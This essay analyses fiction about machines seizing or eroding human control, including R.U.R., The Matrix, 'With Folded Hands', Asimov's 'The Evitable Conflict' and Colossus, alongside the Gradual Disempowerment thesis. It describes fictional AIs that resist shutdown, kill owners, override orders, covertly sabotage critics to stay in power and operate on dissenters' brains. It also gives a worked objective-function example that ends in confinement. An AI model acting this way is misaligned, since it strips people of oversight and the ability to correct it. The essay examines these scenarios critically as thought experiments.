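Butler's scholar reports a comforting view that people need not worry about their happiness while they remain "in any way profitable to the machines". *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, describes people slowly becoming irrelevant once they are no longer useful to the machines. People influence economies, states and cultures explicitly by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also have implicit influence because these systems need them. This implicit influence may matter more, and it is easy to overlook because people have had it in every society so far.

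Governments that live on oil revenue offer some evidence of what happens when a state needs its citizens less. They depend less on their citizens' taxes and tend to be less responsive to them. But even a dictator needs people to serve as police and soldiers, who can refuse an order to shoot. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could remove this last check too.

The obvious remedies may make matters worse. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a comfortable income, people can buy what they need, but they depend on a government that no longer needs them. If one country restricts AI and others do not, the most powerful economies may end up in the countries where people have the least influence. States then face the same problem as the shipowner. In the worst case, Kulveit and colleagues write, people would resemble "cattle in an industrial farm", fed and housed by systems that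 they neither understand nor influence. Butler also compared people to cattle, but he assumed they would be useful to the machines.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the people in this scenario are far too passive. In his view, it leaves out feedback that could slow the problem down, such as organised resistance, and includes only feedback that makes it worse. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers have more recently gone on strike over AI. The European Union, with its stronger protections for workers, might also absorb the shock better than the United States. Jedlička therefore expects conflict and diverging paths rather than a smooth worldwide decline.

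Jedlička is probably right that the decline would not be smooth. It is less certain that resistance would change the outcome, since he concedes that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state with advanced AI could predict and suppress unrest. Jedlička replies that they treat revolt as a side issue. But to refute them, he would have to show that people would fight back, win, and keep the influence they had won.

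Another objection is that handing over decisions might be a good thing. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that humans are often selfish and incompetent, and that AI which really served human interests might govern better and even give people more effective control over their situation. In a comment under *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors answers that loyal AI may not be enough. If several states in an arms race each had a brilliant and loyal AI diplomat, the diplomats might find a way to stop the race or invent cleverer ways to threaten each other. He isn't certain which, and thinks it depends on whether such problems get easier or harder to solve when everyone becomes more intelligent at once.

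The idea of machines as limbs also applies to this debate. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that workers will probably compete with people who use AI assistants before they compete with independent AI systems. At that stage, a worker loses out to a better-equipped human, much as Butler's poor man does to the rich man with the steamship. The scholar's fear becomes relevant only if the assistant later does the job without the human.

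### The four questions

1. *What does the story assume?* People keep improving machines, anyone who stops loses to those who continue, and society changes so much that going back would be deadly.
2. *Does the loss of control follow from those assumptions?* Only if the competitors cannot agree on a limit or force one on each other. The Erewhonians manage it, at a terrible price, so the takeover that the scholar predicts never happens in the novel.
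3. *Which steps serve only the plot?* The potato and the possibility of conscious engines make the treatise more entertaining, but a shipowner with a perfectly mindless boiler faces the same competition.
4. *What survives if the details change?* With AI in place of steam engines, both the dependence and the competition remain. The promise of kind treatment does not, unless the machines still need people for something.

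## Revolts of machine workers in R.U.R. and The Matrix

Unlike Butler's machines, which could take over without wanting anything, the robots in Čapek's *R.U.R.* (1921) want to rule, and they kill almost everyone to do it. The play, written in 1920, set a pattern for later stories in which machine servants revolt.

David Wyllie's English translation of Čapek's *R.U.R.* is complete. Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair's stage version, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923), is shorter, but it has some speeches that Wyllie's lacks, and a few of its figures differ.

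### The cheapest worker

The play takes place on an island, in the factory of Rossum's Universal Robots. Harry Domin, the general manager, tells a visitor named Helena Glory how the business began. The scientist Rossum discovered a substance that behaved like living tissue and spent ten years trying to build a complete human being from it, down to the appendix, to prove that nobody needed God. His nephew, an engineer, thought this ridiculous and wanted to make workers instead. Domin explains that the best sort of worker is "the cheapest worker", so young Rossum left out everything that did not help with the job, such as feeling happy or playing the violin. The robots have excellent memories, no sense of taste and no fear of death. Domin's typist, who is a robot, doesn't object when he offers to have her cut open to prove it.

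In Wyllie's translation, a robot costs $120 with its clothes and three quarters of a cent an hour to run, and it replaces two and a half workers. Factories that don't buy robots go bankrupt. Butler's scholar made the same argument about competition in *Erewhon*. Domin admits that every worker in the world will lose their job, but he sincerely expects that within ten years everything will be free and people will have nothing to do except perfect themselves. He still defends the plan on the day the robots kill him. Among the managers, only Alquist, the head of construction, has doubts. He thinks there was some dignity in getting tired after a day's work, and he later points out that the shareholders dreamed only of dividends.

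### What Gall changed

Even the first robots in R.U.R. are not perfectly docile. Occasionally one smashes whatever it is holding, or stands still and grinds its teeth. The managers call this "robot cramp" and scrap the robot. Helena, who has come on behalf of a League of Humanity to set the robots free, thinks it is the beginning of a soul. Robots also feel so little pain that they push their hands into machinery, so Dr Gall, the head of research, is working on nerves that will make them suffer, to protect the company's goods from damage.

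Helena marries Domin and for years begs Gall to make the robots more like people, hoping that they will then understand people and not hate them. Three years before the revolt, Gall secretly starts altering a few hundred of them, mainly by making them more irritable. He is in love with her, though he insists that the experiment was his own. One of the altered robots, Radius, has the biggest brain in the world and works in the library, where Helena has put him so that he can read everything. He tells her that he wants no master, and when she offers to put him in charge of other robots, he answers, "I wish to be the master of people."

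As the robots stand silently around the house, the managers argue about who is to blame. Gall blames himself, because the robots he changed became aware of their strength and learned to hate. Busman, the commercial director, calculates that Gall changed only one robot in a million, too few to matter much. He says the real cause is that the company made too many robots. It did so because the whole world kept ordering them, and each greedy little order added "its own pebble to the avalanche".

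Busman's figures weaken his argument because they imply that people outnumber the robots. If a few hundred altered robots are one in a million, there are a few hundred million robots altogether, and about two billion people were alive when Čapek wrote the play. One of the managers in the 1923 version says that the robots outnumber people by a thousand to one, which can't be right if Busman is. The robots' jobs matter more than their number. They seize the guns, telegraphs, railways and ships quickly because they already operate them.

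The few hundred robots Gall altered may also matter more than Busman thinks. Ordinary robots obey orders, so they would follow a leader who hates people even if they didn't hate people themselves. Čapek hints at this by starting the revolt in Le Havre, where Gall had sold Damon, the best of his altered robots, to a firm.

### Weapons and births

People first armed the robots to fight human workers who had risen up and begun smashing them, and the robots killed a great many people. Then governments bought robots as soldiers. Helena's nurse, Nana, reads in a newspaper that robot troops have massacred more than 700,000 civilians, and Helena notices that they did it on a commander's orders. In the 1923 version, robot infantry also fire on a crowd in Madrid, killing or wounding 9,000 people. The robots carry out these massacres without resentment, which illustrates the fear Kulveit and colleagues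 have that AI soldiers would never refuse to shoot.

The same newspaper reports another week without a human birth. Alquist thinks that people have sunk into idle pleasure and that women will not bear children for useless men. Nana calls it a punishment from God. Gall doesn't understand it, but says it is as if making robots had offended nature. Čapek never says which explanation is right, and none is biologically plausible. Birth rates have fallen in most rich countries, but nowhere to zero. In the play, though, without births, humanity would die out in about a century even if the robots killed no one.

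### The burnt formula

In *R.U.R.*, the robots of Le Havre form a union and call on all robots to exterminate mankind, keep the factories and railways, and then return to work. Mail stops arriving on the island. When the mail boat finally appears, exactly on time, the managers drink to it because they take a working timetable as proof that people are still in charge. But the boat carries only the robots' leaflets, and one manager observes that robots are very punctual.

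The managers still think they have leverage over the robots. A robot wears out within twenty years and cannot reproduce, and only old Rossum's manuscript explains how to make new ones. Domin had planned to sail away with it and wait for the robots to beg. This was always a poor safeguard, because withholding the formula would take twenty years to finish off the robots, while they could kill everyone on the island in an afternoon. The threat also works only on robots that care about the future, and Domin himself says in his sales talk that his robots don't care about anything.

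Helena burned both copies of the manuscript that morning, hoping people would have children again once there were no more robots. The managers don't know this when they vote to trade the manuscript for their lives. After they find out, Busman takes half a billion in cash out to the robots and dies when he touches the electric fence. The robots then kill everyone in the house except Alquist, who has taken up bricklaying to calm his nerves. Radius spares him because "He works with his hands like a robot." The factory valued workers only for their usefulness, and Radius judges people the same way. According to the plot summary printed with the 1923 version, the robots "saved the wrong man", since a builder cannot reconstruct the formula.

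In the last act of R.U.R., the robots are still hard at work and have run out of room for their products, which nobody is left to use. They have searched the whole world for people who might know how to make robots and found none. When Alquist asks why they killed everyone, one robot replies, "You gave us weapons." Damon adds that robots must kill and dominate to be like people, as the history books show. Another robot says that they gained their souls through pain and horror. Gall's industrial improvement may have contributed to this.

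Then Alquist finds two of Gall's robots laughing together, Primus and a girl whom Gall had modelled on Helena. When Alquist says he will dissect her, Primus offers to die in her place, and when Alquist agrees to take Primus, she offers herself. Alquist sends them out into the world as Adam and Eve. Gall had thought her beautiful but no good for work, so the robot who may start a new race is a failure by young Rossum's standard. Čapek doesn't explain how the couple could have children, even though the robots have just complained that people made them unable to breed.

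### The chances to stop

People in R.U.R. have many chances to prevent the revolt, such as the universities' petitions, the governments' demand for bigger robot armies and the standing order to destroy any robot that has had a fit. Some of the chances appear only in the 1923 version.

| Chance to stop | Why people did not take it |
|---|---|
| Factories could have kept their human workers. | Their competitors would have ruined them. |
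| Workers rose up against the robots. | People armed the robots, and Domin saw only a passing stage on the way to a better world. |
| Governments could have kept robots out of their armies. | They wanted stronger armies. |
| Universities asked for limits when births fell. | The shareholders refused. Nobody dared to demand a complete halt, because the public liked having robots do the work. |
| Gall could have said no to Helena. | He loved her, and he was curious. |
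| The company could have destroyed Radius after his fit. | Helena felt sorry for him and overrode the order. |
| Domin noticed warning signs six months before the revolt. | He ordered a gunboat and kept the factory running. |
| The managers believed for an hour that the revolt had failed. | Domin wanted to build more factories, and a different robot for every country. |

Under Domin's last plan, new robots would speak different languages, and their makers would train them to hate each other. The plan is ugly but has some logic. The existing robots could all act on one leaflet because they were all the same product. Dividing the new ones would make a worldwide robot union much harder to organise, though it would also leave each country with an army of robots trained to hate.

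If Gall had refused and the company had destroyed Radius, the revolt would have lost its leader, but the robots would still have held the guns and done all the work. Before any fighting reaches the island, Gall wonders whether it is "already too late to go back". People have probably lost control by then, though nobody in the play could say exactly when.

### What Čapek said about the play

The play soon reached London, where George Bernard Shaw and G. K. Chesterton took part in a public discussion of it. Čapek thought the critics paid too much attention to the robots. Seton Hill University's introduction, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, quotes his reply in the *Saturday Review*, where he wrote that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots". He also wrote that the product of the human brain "has escaped the control of human hands", and called this the comedy of science. Jordan's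 *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'* connects the remark with the First World War, whose mechanical and chemical weapons had appalled Čapek.

In the same reply, Čapek said that each of his characters was right in their own way: Domin about freeing people from drudgery, Alquist about what progress does to people, Busman about supplying what the world needs, and Helena in her fear of the machinery. This fits the list of missed chances, since nobody on the island means humanity harm and several of the worst decisions come from affection or pity.

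### *The Matrix* and "The Second Renaissance"

*The Matrix* (1999), written and directed by the Wachowskis, begins long after the machines have won. A programmer who calls himself Neo learns that his city is a simulation and that his real body lies in one of the many capsules where machines grow people. Morpheus, the rebel who frees him, says nobody remembers who struck first, but people darkened the sky because the machines ran on solar power.

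"The Second Renaissance", a two-part cartoon in the anthology film *The Animatrix* (2003), tells the history behind *The Matrix*. People build robots as servants, and one robot, B1-66ER, kills its owner after discovering that he is going to scrap it. At its trial, the prosecutors argue that an owner may destroy his property, and the robot says that it did not want to die. The world's leaders order the destruction of B1-66ER and every machine of its kind. Robots and human sympathisers protest, but the authorities crush them.

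The surviving machines establish their own country, Zero One. Its products are so good that human economies decline, and the human governments blockade it. The United Nations rejects Zero One's application to join, and the human governments then attack with nuclear weapons. Heat and radiation harm the machines much less than they would harm people, and the machines fight back and conquer one territory after another. The humans black out the sky, but this fails to stop the machines, which start using human bodies as a source of energy. The human leaders finally sign a surrender that gives the machines everyone's bodies.

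In *R.U.R.* people hand the machines more and more power. In the cartoon they refuse to recognise the machines as persons or as a state, and each refusal leaves the machines with fewer peaceful options. A trial that recognised B1-66ER's wish to live, or a seat for Zero One at the United Nations, would probably have prevented the war. It is much less clear that people would have stayed in charge, because Zero One was already out-producing everyone else, and a long peace might have ended in the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The cartoon makes a good case against attacking the machines, but a weaker one that fair treatment would have preserved human power.

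In the film's sequels, even the people who think they have escaped remain captive. Some humans always reject the simulation, so the machines let them live in an underground city called Zion. Periodically, the machines destroy the city and kill its inhabitants, and a few people chosen from inside the simulation then rebuild it.

### The human battery

Morpheus explains why the machines keep people alive by holding up a battery. The human body, he says, produces more electricity than a 120-volt battery and over 25,000 BTUs of heat. (A BTU, or British thermal unit, is a quantity of energy, so the figure means little without a length of time.)

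A body can't give out more energy than it takes in as food. An adult who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day takes in about 8.4 million joules. Spread over the 86,400 seconds in a day, that is about 97 watts, roughly the power of an old-fashioned light bulb. Nearly all of it leaves the body as heat, and physics limits how much of that heat any engine can turn into electricity. The largest possible fraction is

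1 − (temperature of the surroundings ÷ temperature of the body),

with both temperatures in kelvin, which start from absolute zero. For a body at 310 K (37°C) in a room at 293 K (20°C), this comes to about 5.5%, or 5 watts per person. If the machines burned the same food in a power station that was 40% efficient, they would get about 39 watts, more than seven times as much, and they wouldn't have to simulate a city for anyone.

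The machines in The Matrix also have to feed their captives, and crops don't grow under a black sky. Morpheus says that the machines liquefy the dead and feed them to the living, but a corpse contains enough energy to feed one person for a few months at most, and the captives live for years. He also says that the machines have a form of fusion. If so, they have a real source of energy and are wasting some of it by keeping people alive.

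None of this affects the revolt, the war or the defeat, which happen before the machines connect anyone to anything. The premise only has to explain why the machines don't kill the humans they defeated, and another reason could replace it. They might want to use human brains as computers, for example. A brain runs on only about 20 watts, but machines that can simulate a whole world for the human race don't seem to need more computing power. They might also keep people out of curiosity, or because an old rule forbids exterminating them.

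The story does need some such reason, because the captivity isn't stable without one. Captives who use more energy than they yield are not "profitable to the machines", as Butler's scholar puts it. In *The Matrix Reloaded* (2003), Neo insists that the machines need human beings to survive. The Architect, the program that designed the simulation, answers that there are "levels of survival" they are prepared to accept. If he means it, the machines will keep people alive only as long as it is convenient.

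### Agent Smith's virus

The film's best-known argument against humanity comes from Agent Smith, a program that hunts rebels inside the simulation. After capturing Morpheus and drugging him to get the access codes to Zion, Smith tells him that he tried to classify the human species and decided that people are not really mammals. He claims that every mammal instinctively reaches a balance with its surroundings, while humans, like a virus, multiply until they have used up everything and then move on. He concludes that "human beings are a disease, a cancer of this planet" and that the machines are the cure.

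The zoology is wrong. In 1944 the US Coast Guard put 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island, off Alaska, where they had no predators. By 1963 there were about 6,000, and they had stripped the island of the lichen they ate in winter. Almost all of them died the following winter. Mammal populations stay in balance when hunger, disease or predators limit them, and instinct contributes little.

The Wachowskis give this speech to a villain in the middle of an interrogation, and nobody in the scene is in a condition to reply. A little later Smith sends his colleagues away and confesses that he hates the simulation, can't stand the smell of people and wants to get out. His diagnosis of humanity looks less like a finding after that. (Whether it has any moral weight is a question about human supremacy, and a villain can be right.)

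### Revolt without resentment

A revolt seems to require machines that resent their position or want to be free, and nothing about machine labour guarantees either. In R.U.R., Domin's robot typist would walk to the dissecting room if he told her to, and a factory that could build only robots like her would never face a revolt by its own products. If the servants in a story simply start wanting freedom one day, the writer has assumed a desire that needed to be explained.

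The takeover in *R.U.R.* would still be fairly plausible if the robots felt no resentment. The robot soldiers who massacre 700,000 people are following a human order. Millions of armed robots who obey any order in the right form could exterminate humanity because of a forged message or one ambitious general. They could also do it out of devotion to work. In their leaflet the robots call man a parasite and insist that work must continue, and after the killing they go on producing goods for nobody. A machine that valued production above everything might remove idle people as calmly as the factory scraps a faulty robot. It would resemble Hawking's engineer, who floods the anthill without hating ants, more than a rebelling slave.

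In "The Second Renaissance", B1-66ER wants to stay alive, which doesn't require resenting anyone. Staying switched on is the standard example of an instrumental goal, since a robot butler can't do its job once it has been scrapped. The later war requires even less feeling from the machines, because the human governments start it out of fear of a rival that is beating them in trade.

Part of the stories' moral depends on the machines' resentment. If machines revolt because people treat them badly, people can prevent a revolt by treating them better. Better treatment won't prevent one caused by a forged order or an excessive love of production. It doesn't reliably help in *R.U.R.* either, where Helena is the only person who is consistently kind to the robots, and Radius, whose life she saves, leads the attack on her house. After the robots have surrounded the house, she confesses that she had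 Gall make them more human so that they would hate people less. Domin replies, "Nobody could hate man as much as man!"

A revolt also requires the machines to side with each other, though a robot in Hamburg has more to do with its owner than with a robot in Le Havre. Čapek deals with this by making all the robots alike, with one manufacturer and the same habits of obedience. In "The Second Renaissance", people create the alliance themselves when they condemn every machine of the same kind in response to one killing.

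### The four questions

For *R.U.R.*:

1. *What does the story assume?* Robots can do any job for almost nothing, soldiering included, and a few of them want to rule.
2. *Does the loss of control follow from those assumptions?* It does once robots run the weapons, ships and telegraphs and will obey a robot leader. It would not if people had kept an army and some power stations in human hands.
3. *Which steps serve only the plot?* The burnt manuscript determines how long the robots outlive their victims, but the managers had already lost. The end of human births is a second catastrophe that the revolt doesn't need.
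4. *What survives if the details change?* With software in place of artificial flesh, and a false order in place of hatred, people still depend on armed workers whom they can't replace.

For *The Matrix* and "The Second Renaissance":

1. *What does the story assume?* Machines want to go on existing, they produce more than people can, and human governments reject every settlement.
2. *Does the loss of control follow from those assumptions?* War very likely follows, and so does defeat if the machines can survive nuclear weapons. Captivity follows only if the winners have some use for the losers.
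3. *Which steps serve only the plot?* The batteries do, and so does the simulated city, since unconscious prisoners would be easier to keep.
4. *What survives if the details change?* A state that fears a more productive rival may still attack it and lose. If the machines have no use for people, the survivors can't count on being kept alive.

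## Machines that protect people too well in With Folded Hands

The machines in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" follow their single instruction, "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm", so faithfully that people have nothing left to decide, even though the machines never revolt. The story first appeared in the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* (1947), and Moskowitz later reprinted it in the anthology *Doorway Into Time*.

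### A free trial

Underhill sells clumsy household androids in the small town of Two Rivers. One day he finds a new shop run by small, graceful black robots called humanoids. One brain, the Central, controls them all from the distant planet Wing IV. The humanoids offer every home a free trial and ask people to sign over their property in return for complete service. Underhill says he would rather run his own business and take care of himself. A humanoid tells him that this is impossible under the Prime Directive, the instruction humanoids follow, because people no longer need to care for themselves.

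The humanoids take over Two Rivers without firing a shot. One of Underhill's salesmen quits because his new humanoid says he doesn't have to work any more. The bank stops lending to Underhill because his competitor is financially solid. The judges already have humanoid assistants, and within days the courts have taken his business away. Competition from robots ruins people in *R.U.R.* too, but those robots still need guns to complete their takeover.

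The humanoids respect the wishes of Underhill's wife, Aurora, only while she wants them to stay. At first they seem to take orders. When Underhill tells one to leave his house, it replies that Aurora has accepted the trial and that it can go only if she asks. Later he finds her in tears, and she asks him whether they can ever get rid of the humanoids. The one standing beside them answers that its function is to serve all men forever.

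### How guarding defeats obeying

The Directive requires the humanoids both to obey people and to guard them, and these duties conflict whenever somebody wants to do something risky. The humanoids put guarding first. That would be sensible in an emergency, such as when a furious drunk asks a robot for a knife, but almost everything people do carries some risk, so the rule applies constantly.

The humanoids consider driving dangerous, so every car will get a humanoid driver. Stoves are hot and needles are sharp, so Aurora has to give up cooking and sewing. Her son loses his football and his pocketknife. When Underhill asks sarcastically whether the new games room will contain wooden blocks, a humanoid explains that wood is dangerously hard and offers him plastic ones. Only humanoids can work the bathroom taps and open the windows, because someone might drown himself or jump. They also confiscate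 Aurora's sweets, because they say the slightest excess weight shortens life.

These dangers are real, though mostly tiny. People accept small risks when an activity is worth it to them, but the Directive makes no allowance for that worth, so even the smallest risk justifies a ban. The humanoids' competence makes the bans more likely. A busy parent lets a child use scissors partly because she can't do all the cutting herself, but the humanoids can do every task safely, so they never have to let a person take a risk to get something done.

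The humanoids then extend their protection from bodies to minds. They take away Aurora's novels because the books are about unhappy people in dangerous situations, a reason that makes sense only if unhappiness is a kind of harm. Most people would think better of a guardian that cared about misery as well as physical injury, but this concern also requires the humanoids to put right the unhappiness of anyone who hates living under them.

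Underhill's daughter Gay gives up the violin because she could never play as well as her humanoid teacher. This is one of the family's losses that doesn't follow from the Directive, since nobody has forbidden her to play. A child might well feel that way, but people still play chess decades after computers began beating the best players.

### The locked Directive

The Underhills' lodger, a sick old man named Sledge, turns out to have invented the humanoids. As a young physicist on Wing IV, he made a discovery that unintentionally led to a weapon that wiped out most life on the planet. He then set out to build machines that nobody could use for war or crime. Politicians and military adventurers wanted robots without such limits so that they could loot other planets. Sledge therefore designed the Central to protect the Directive from all human interference, and he had good reason, since robots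 that obeyed anyone would have obeyed these people too.

Sledge began to doubt his work when a man broke into his office to kill him. The humanoids seized the man and operated on him, and afterwards he grinned and whispered that he liked them. Sledge toured the planet, found people sitting idle in luxury, and tried to change the Directive so that they could risk their lives. The humanoids stopped him, telling him that he had become as dangerous as any other man. He had built in a rule that they could not touch or interfere with him unless he asked, but it ranked below the Directive.

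People had lost control years earlier, when Sledge sealed the Central, but he didn't notice because he had not yet wanted to change anything. The mayor in the story of the pumps also discovers that control is already lost when he takes out the key.

In the apartment over Underhill's garage, the two men build a device to destroy the Central from 109 light-years away. It fails because the humanoids have known about it from the start and have shielded the Central, using what they learned from the man who tried to kill Sledge. They let Sledge finish because his device will also give them unlimited energy, so that they can serve people forever. When he collapses, the humanoid in the room refuses to help him because his exemption is back in force now that the Directive is safe again. The humanoids treat him only after he gives up the exemption.

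### Surgery for the unhappy

The next day Sledge is sitting up in hospital, cheerful, with bandages on the back of his head. A humanoid tells Underhill that they have removed a tumour that had made Sledge imagine he invented the humanoids and disliked the Directive. Underhill knows this is a lie. On the drive home his own humanoid notices that he is shaking and asks what is wrong. He says he is perfectly happy and that it won't have to operate on him, then folds his hands because there is nothing else to do with them.

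The operation is the last step in the humanoids' reasoning. If someone is miserable under perfect care, a guardian can change either the care or the person. The Directive doesn't let the humanoids change the care, so they change the person. They see Sledge's objection as a symptom, and they operate without anger or any wish to punish him.

Surgery also destroys the evidence that something is wrong. In a survey of Two Rivers, everyone would say they were content, some because they had been operated on and others, like Underhill, because they feared an operation.

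### The crib and the sequel

Williamson said in *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (McCaffery, 1991) that he wrote the story just after the Second World War, when the atomic bomb had made people fear that well-meant inventions could end in disaster. He had also begun a story about an astronaut whose robot companion could survive heat, cold and radiation that would hurt a human. That story made him think about the many ways people are inferior to machines, and he arrived at the theme that "the perfect machine would prove to be perfectly destructive".

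Much later Williamson noticed a more personal source for the story. He had spent his first three years on a remote ranch in the mountains of Mexico, where his mother was afraid of scorpions, mountain lions and kidnappers. She kept him in a crib that became what he called "a psychological prison", and he couldn't hate her for it because he loved her. The scorpions were real, and she was right to keep a baby away from them, but unlike the humanoids, she eventually let him out.

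John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding*, wanted a sequel and was interested in psychic powers, so Williamson gave the human rebels psychic powers in his novel *The Humanoids* (1949). A physicist named Forester joins them and tries to change the Directive. He fails, the humanoids treat his mind, and he wakes thirty years later with no wish to resist. Williamson intended a tragedy, told from the viewpoint of people whom the humanoids had brainwashed into thinking they were happy. He said that about fifty newspapers reviewed the book and no two reviewers read the ending the same way. Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids* calls the novel "more hopeful" than the original story. Such disagreement is understandable because readers have only Forester's word that he is happy and can't tell whether he is damaged.

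In *Wonder's Child*, an interview with Tibbetts, Williamson said that the original story made the same point "more effectively". He also called the humanoids a metaphor for a society that increasingly limits the individual as technology comes to drive it. According to Williamson's friend Frederik Pohl, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky considered the novel the best non-technical description yet written of how real artificial intelligence was likely to operate.

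### The Three Laws and "The Evitable Conflict"

Stoddard, in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, reads "With Folded Hands" as a fresh look at Isaac Asimov's benevolent robots, which readers of *Astounding* already knew well. Asimov had set out his Three Laws of Robotics in "Runaround" (1942). In short:

1. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm.
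2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless this conflicts with the first two laws.

Asimov's Three Laws explicitly rank protecting people above obeying them, as the humanoids do in practice. The problem is the First Law's clause forbidding a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. A robot that watches a man ride a motorcycle is letting him risk injury, and if he orders it not to interfere, the First Law overrides his order. If robots applied the Three Laws as strictly as the humanoids apply the Prime Directive, the result would be the same as in Two Rivers.

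In "The Evitable Conflict" (June 1950), Asimov draws a different conclusion from them. In 2052, four great computers called the Machines run the world's economy, one in each region. They should not make mistakes, yet a canal has fallen behind schedule and a steel company has produced too much. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, finds that the mistakes have hurt people connected with the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. He suspects its members of disobeying the Machines' instructions to discredit them, and he wants to suppress the society.

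The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him that the Machines are making these mistakes on purpose. They have concluded that humanity needs them for its peace and prosperity, so anyone who might get rid of them is a danger to humanity. They arrange small losses that remove such people from influence, and they do no more harm than this requires. They keep their actions secret because people who found out would be angry and resist. Even these small losses seem to break the First Law, but Calvin explains that the Machines have generalised it to forbid harming *humanity*, or letting humanity come to harm by doing nothing.

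In later novels Asimov made this an explicit law, which he called the Zeroth Law because it ranked above the other three. It allows a robot to sacrifice one person for the general good, which the First Law forbids. The person's safety then depends on the robot's estimate of what is best for billions of people, and it would be hard to prove such an estimate wrong.

The new law also makes self-protection more important. The Third Law puts it last, but Machines that believe humanity can't do without them have to protect themselves for humanity's sake. The humanoids defend the Central because Sledge designed it to protect itself. Nobody designed the Machines to stay in power, but it became an instrumental goal because it helped them protect humanity.

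Byerley is horrified, but Calvin approves. She argues that humanity never really controlled its future, because economic and natural forces that people didn't understand always shaped it. The Machines understand those forces and can use them for everyone's benefit. (Colossus, the defence computer in D. F. Jones's novel, also claims to rule for humanity's good.) Calvin is right that people were never fully in charge. But they have slowly learned to resist many of those forces, for example by building irrigation canals to protect against drought, whereas the Machines take influence away from anyone who begins to resist them. Calvin also has to trust that the Machines are right about what is good for humanity. If they were wrong, the critics most likely to point it out would be the first to lose their influence.

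### A machine that counts injuries

These machines become dangerous because they pursue one good, such as safety or prosperity, and ignore others that matter to people. Scott and Yampolskiy (2019) note in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* that an AI failure can be bad in some respects and good in others. They imagine a superintelligence that enslaves people in boot camps, keeping them in the best possible physical condition and the worst possible emotional state.

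An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A machine looks after a town of 1,000 people, and its only aim is to minimize injuries. If people live freely, there are 60 injuries a year. If the machine shuts everyone in padded rooms, there are 2. It chooses the padded rooms, and would do so even if freedom caused only 3 injuries a year.

The designer could penalize the machine for confining people. If locking up one person for a year counts as a tenth of an injury, locking up the whole town scores 2 + 100 = 102. Leaving everyone free scores 60, so the machine leaves the town alone. But it might decide person by person. Suppose 20 of the townspeople play football, and each has a 50% chance of one injury a year. Leaving a footballer free scores 0.5 and confining him scores about 0.1, so the machine would put the footballers in padded rooms, along with anyone else whose hobby is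 as dangerous.

The designer might measure unhappiness instead, and count each year in which a person complains as a tenth of an injury. Free people in this town don't complain, and confined people complain every year. The machine can also perform an operation that permanently stops complaints and counts as one injury. The scores below are for an average person who lives 80 years, and the machine chooses the option with the lowest total.

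| What the machine does | Injuries | Complaints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the person free | 4.8 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Confines the person | 0.16 | 8 | 8.16 |
| Operates, then confines the person | 1.16 | 0 | 1.16 |

The designer told the machine to consider people's feelings, which gave it a reason to operate on the brains of those who complained. If it could ignore complaints, it would confine people without operating on them.

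### Knowing and caring

It may seem that only a rather stupid machine would do all this. Nobody who asks for protection from harm wants to have their doorknobs removed, and a brain that can run a planet should understand that.

A machine would probably know what its makers meant, but that doesn't mean it would care. A tax lawyer may know exactly what a law was for and still tell her clients about the loophole. The humanoids understand people well enough to write seductive brochures and invent a plausible tumour, and they can consult their inventor, Sledge. He says of the Directive that he "never meant it to be applied so thoroughly", but when he tries to correct it, they conclude that he has become a threat to it.

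The objection is still partly right, because a designer could try to build a machine that aims to do what people mean rather than follow their instructions literally. Today's chatbots manage this with most everyday requests. If someone asks for a quick way to lose ten pounds, a chatbot assumes they want to do it safely. But the makers have to give the machine that aim, because it doesn't acquire it just by being intelligent.

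Even a machine built to follow Sledge's intentions might not have saved Two Rivers. When he built the Central, he had lost faith in people and wanted machines that could save them from themselves. He changed his mind only after he saw the results, and a machine that followed his original intentions could have resisted him just as firmly. Sledge needed a machine that would let him change his mind, but if he had kept a way to rewrite the Directive, the men who wanted a robot army could have tried to take it from him.

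### The four questions

For "With Folded Hands":

1. *What does the story assume?* One brain controls machines that do everything better than people, it puts guarding before obeying, and nobody can change its instruction.
2. *Does the loss of control follow from those assumptions?* Yes. It would not if obeying came first, because Aurora could then send the humanoids away.
3. *Which steps serve only the plot?* The secret weapon in the garage apartment provides suspense, but people lost control long before Sledge started building it.
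4. *What survives if the details change?* A machine that cared only about long life would confiscate the sweets too. The surgery survives wherever a machine counts contentment and doesn't mind how people come by it.

For "The Evitable Conflict":

1. *What does the story assume?* The Machines run the economy better than people can, and they put humanity's good before any one person's.
2. *Does the loss of control follow from those assumptions?* It does once the Machines treat their own removal as harm to humanity and can act in secret. It might not if people could check their calculations and catch the deliberate mistakes.
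3. *Which steps serve only the plot?* The Society for Humanity gives Byerley a mystery to solve, but the Machines would have the same reason to sideline a lone economist with a plan to replace them.
4. *What survives if the details change?* Any system that considers itself indispensable to a good cause has a reason to weaken its critics, whether the cause is prosperity, public health or peace.

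## Defence computers that take power in Colossus and The Terminator

The computer in D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) protects its power by threatening to destroy cities with missiles its own government gave it, whereas Asimov's Machines use small, secret acts of sabotage. Joseph Sargent's film version, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), tells nearly the same story. *The Terminator* (1984) introduced a much larger audience to another defence computer, Skynet, which attacks without making any demands.

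### A defence that nobody can switch off

Professor Charles Forbin builds Colossus inside the Rocky Mountains to control the nuclear weapons of the United States of North America and answer a nuclear attack automatically. The President is eager to activate it and be rid of the responsibility, but Forbin has misgivings. When a worried colleague suggests banning scientists from reading *Frankenstein*, Forbin replies that it should be compulsory for everyone else (Dellinger, 2019, *The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones*).

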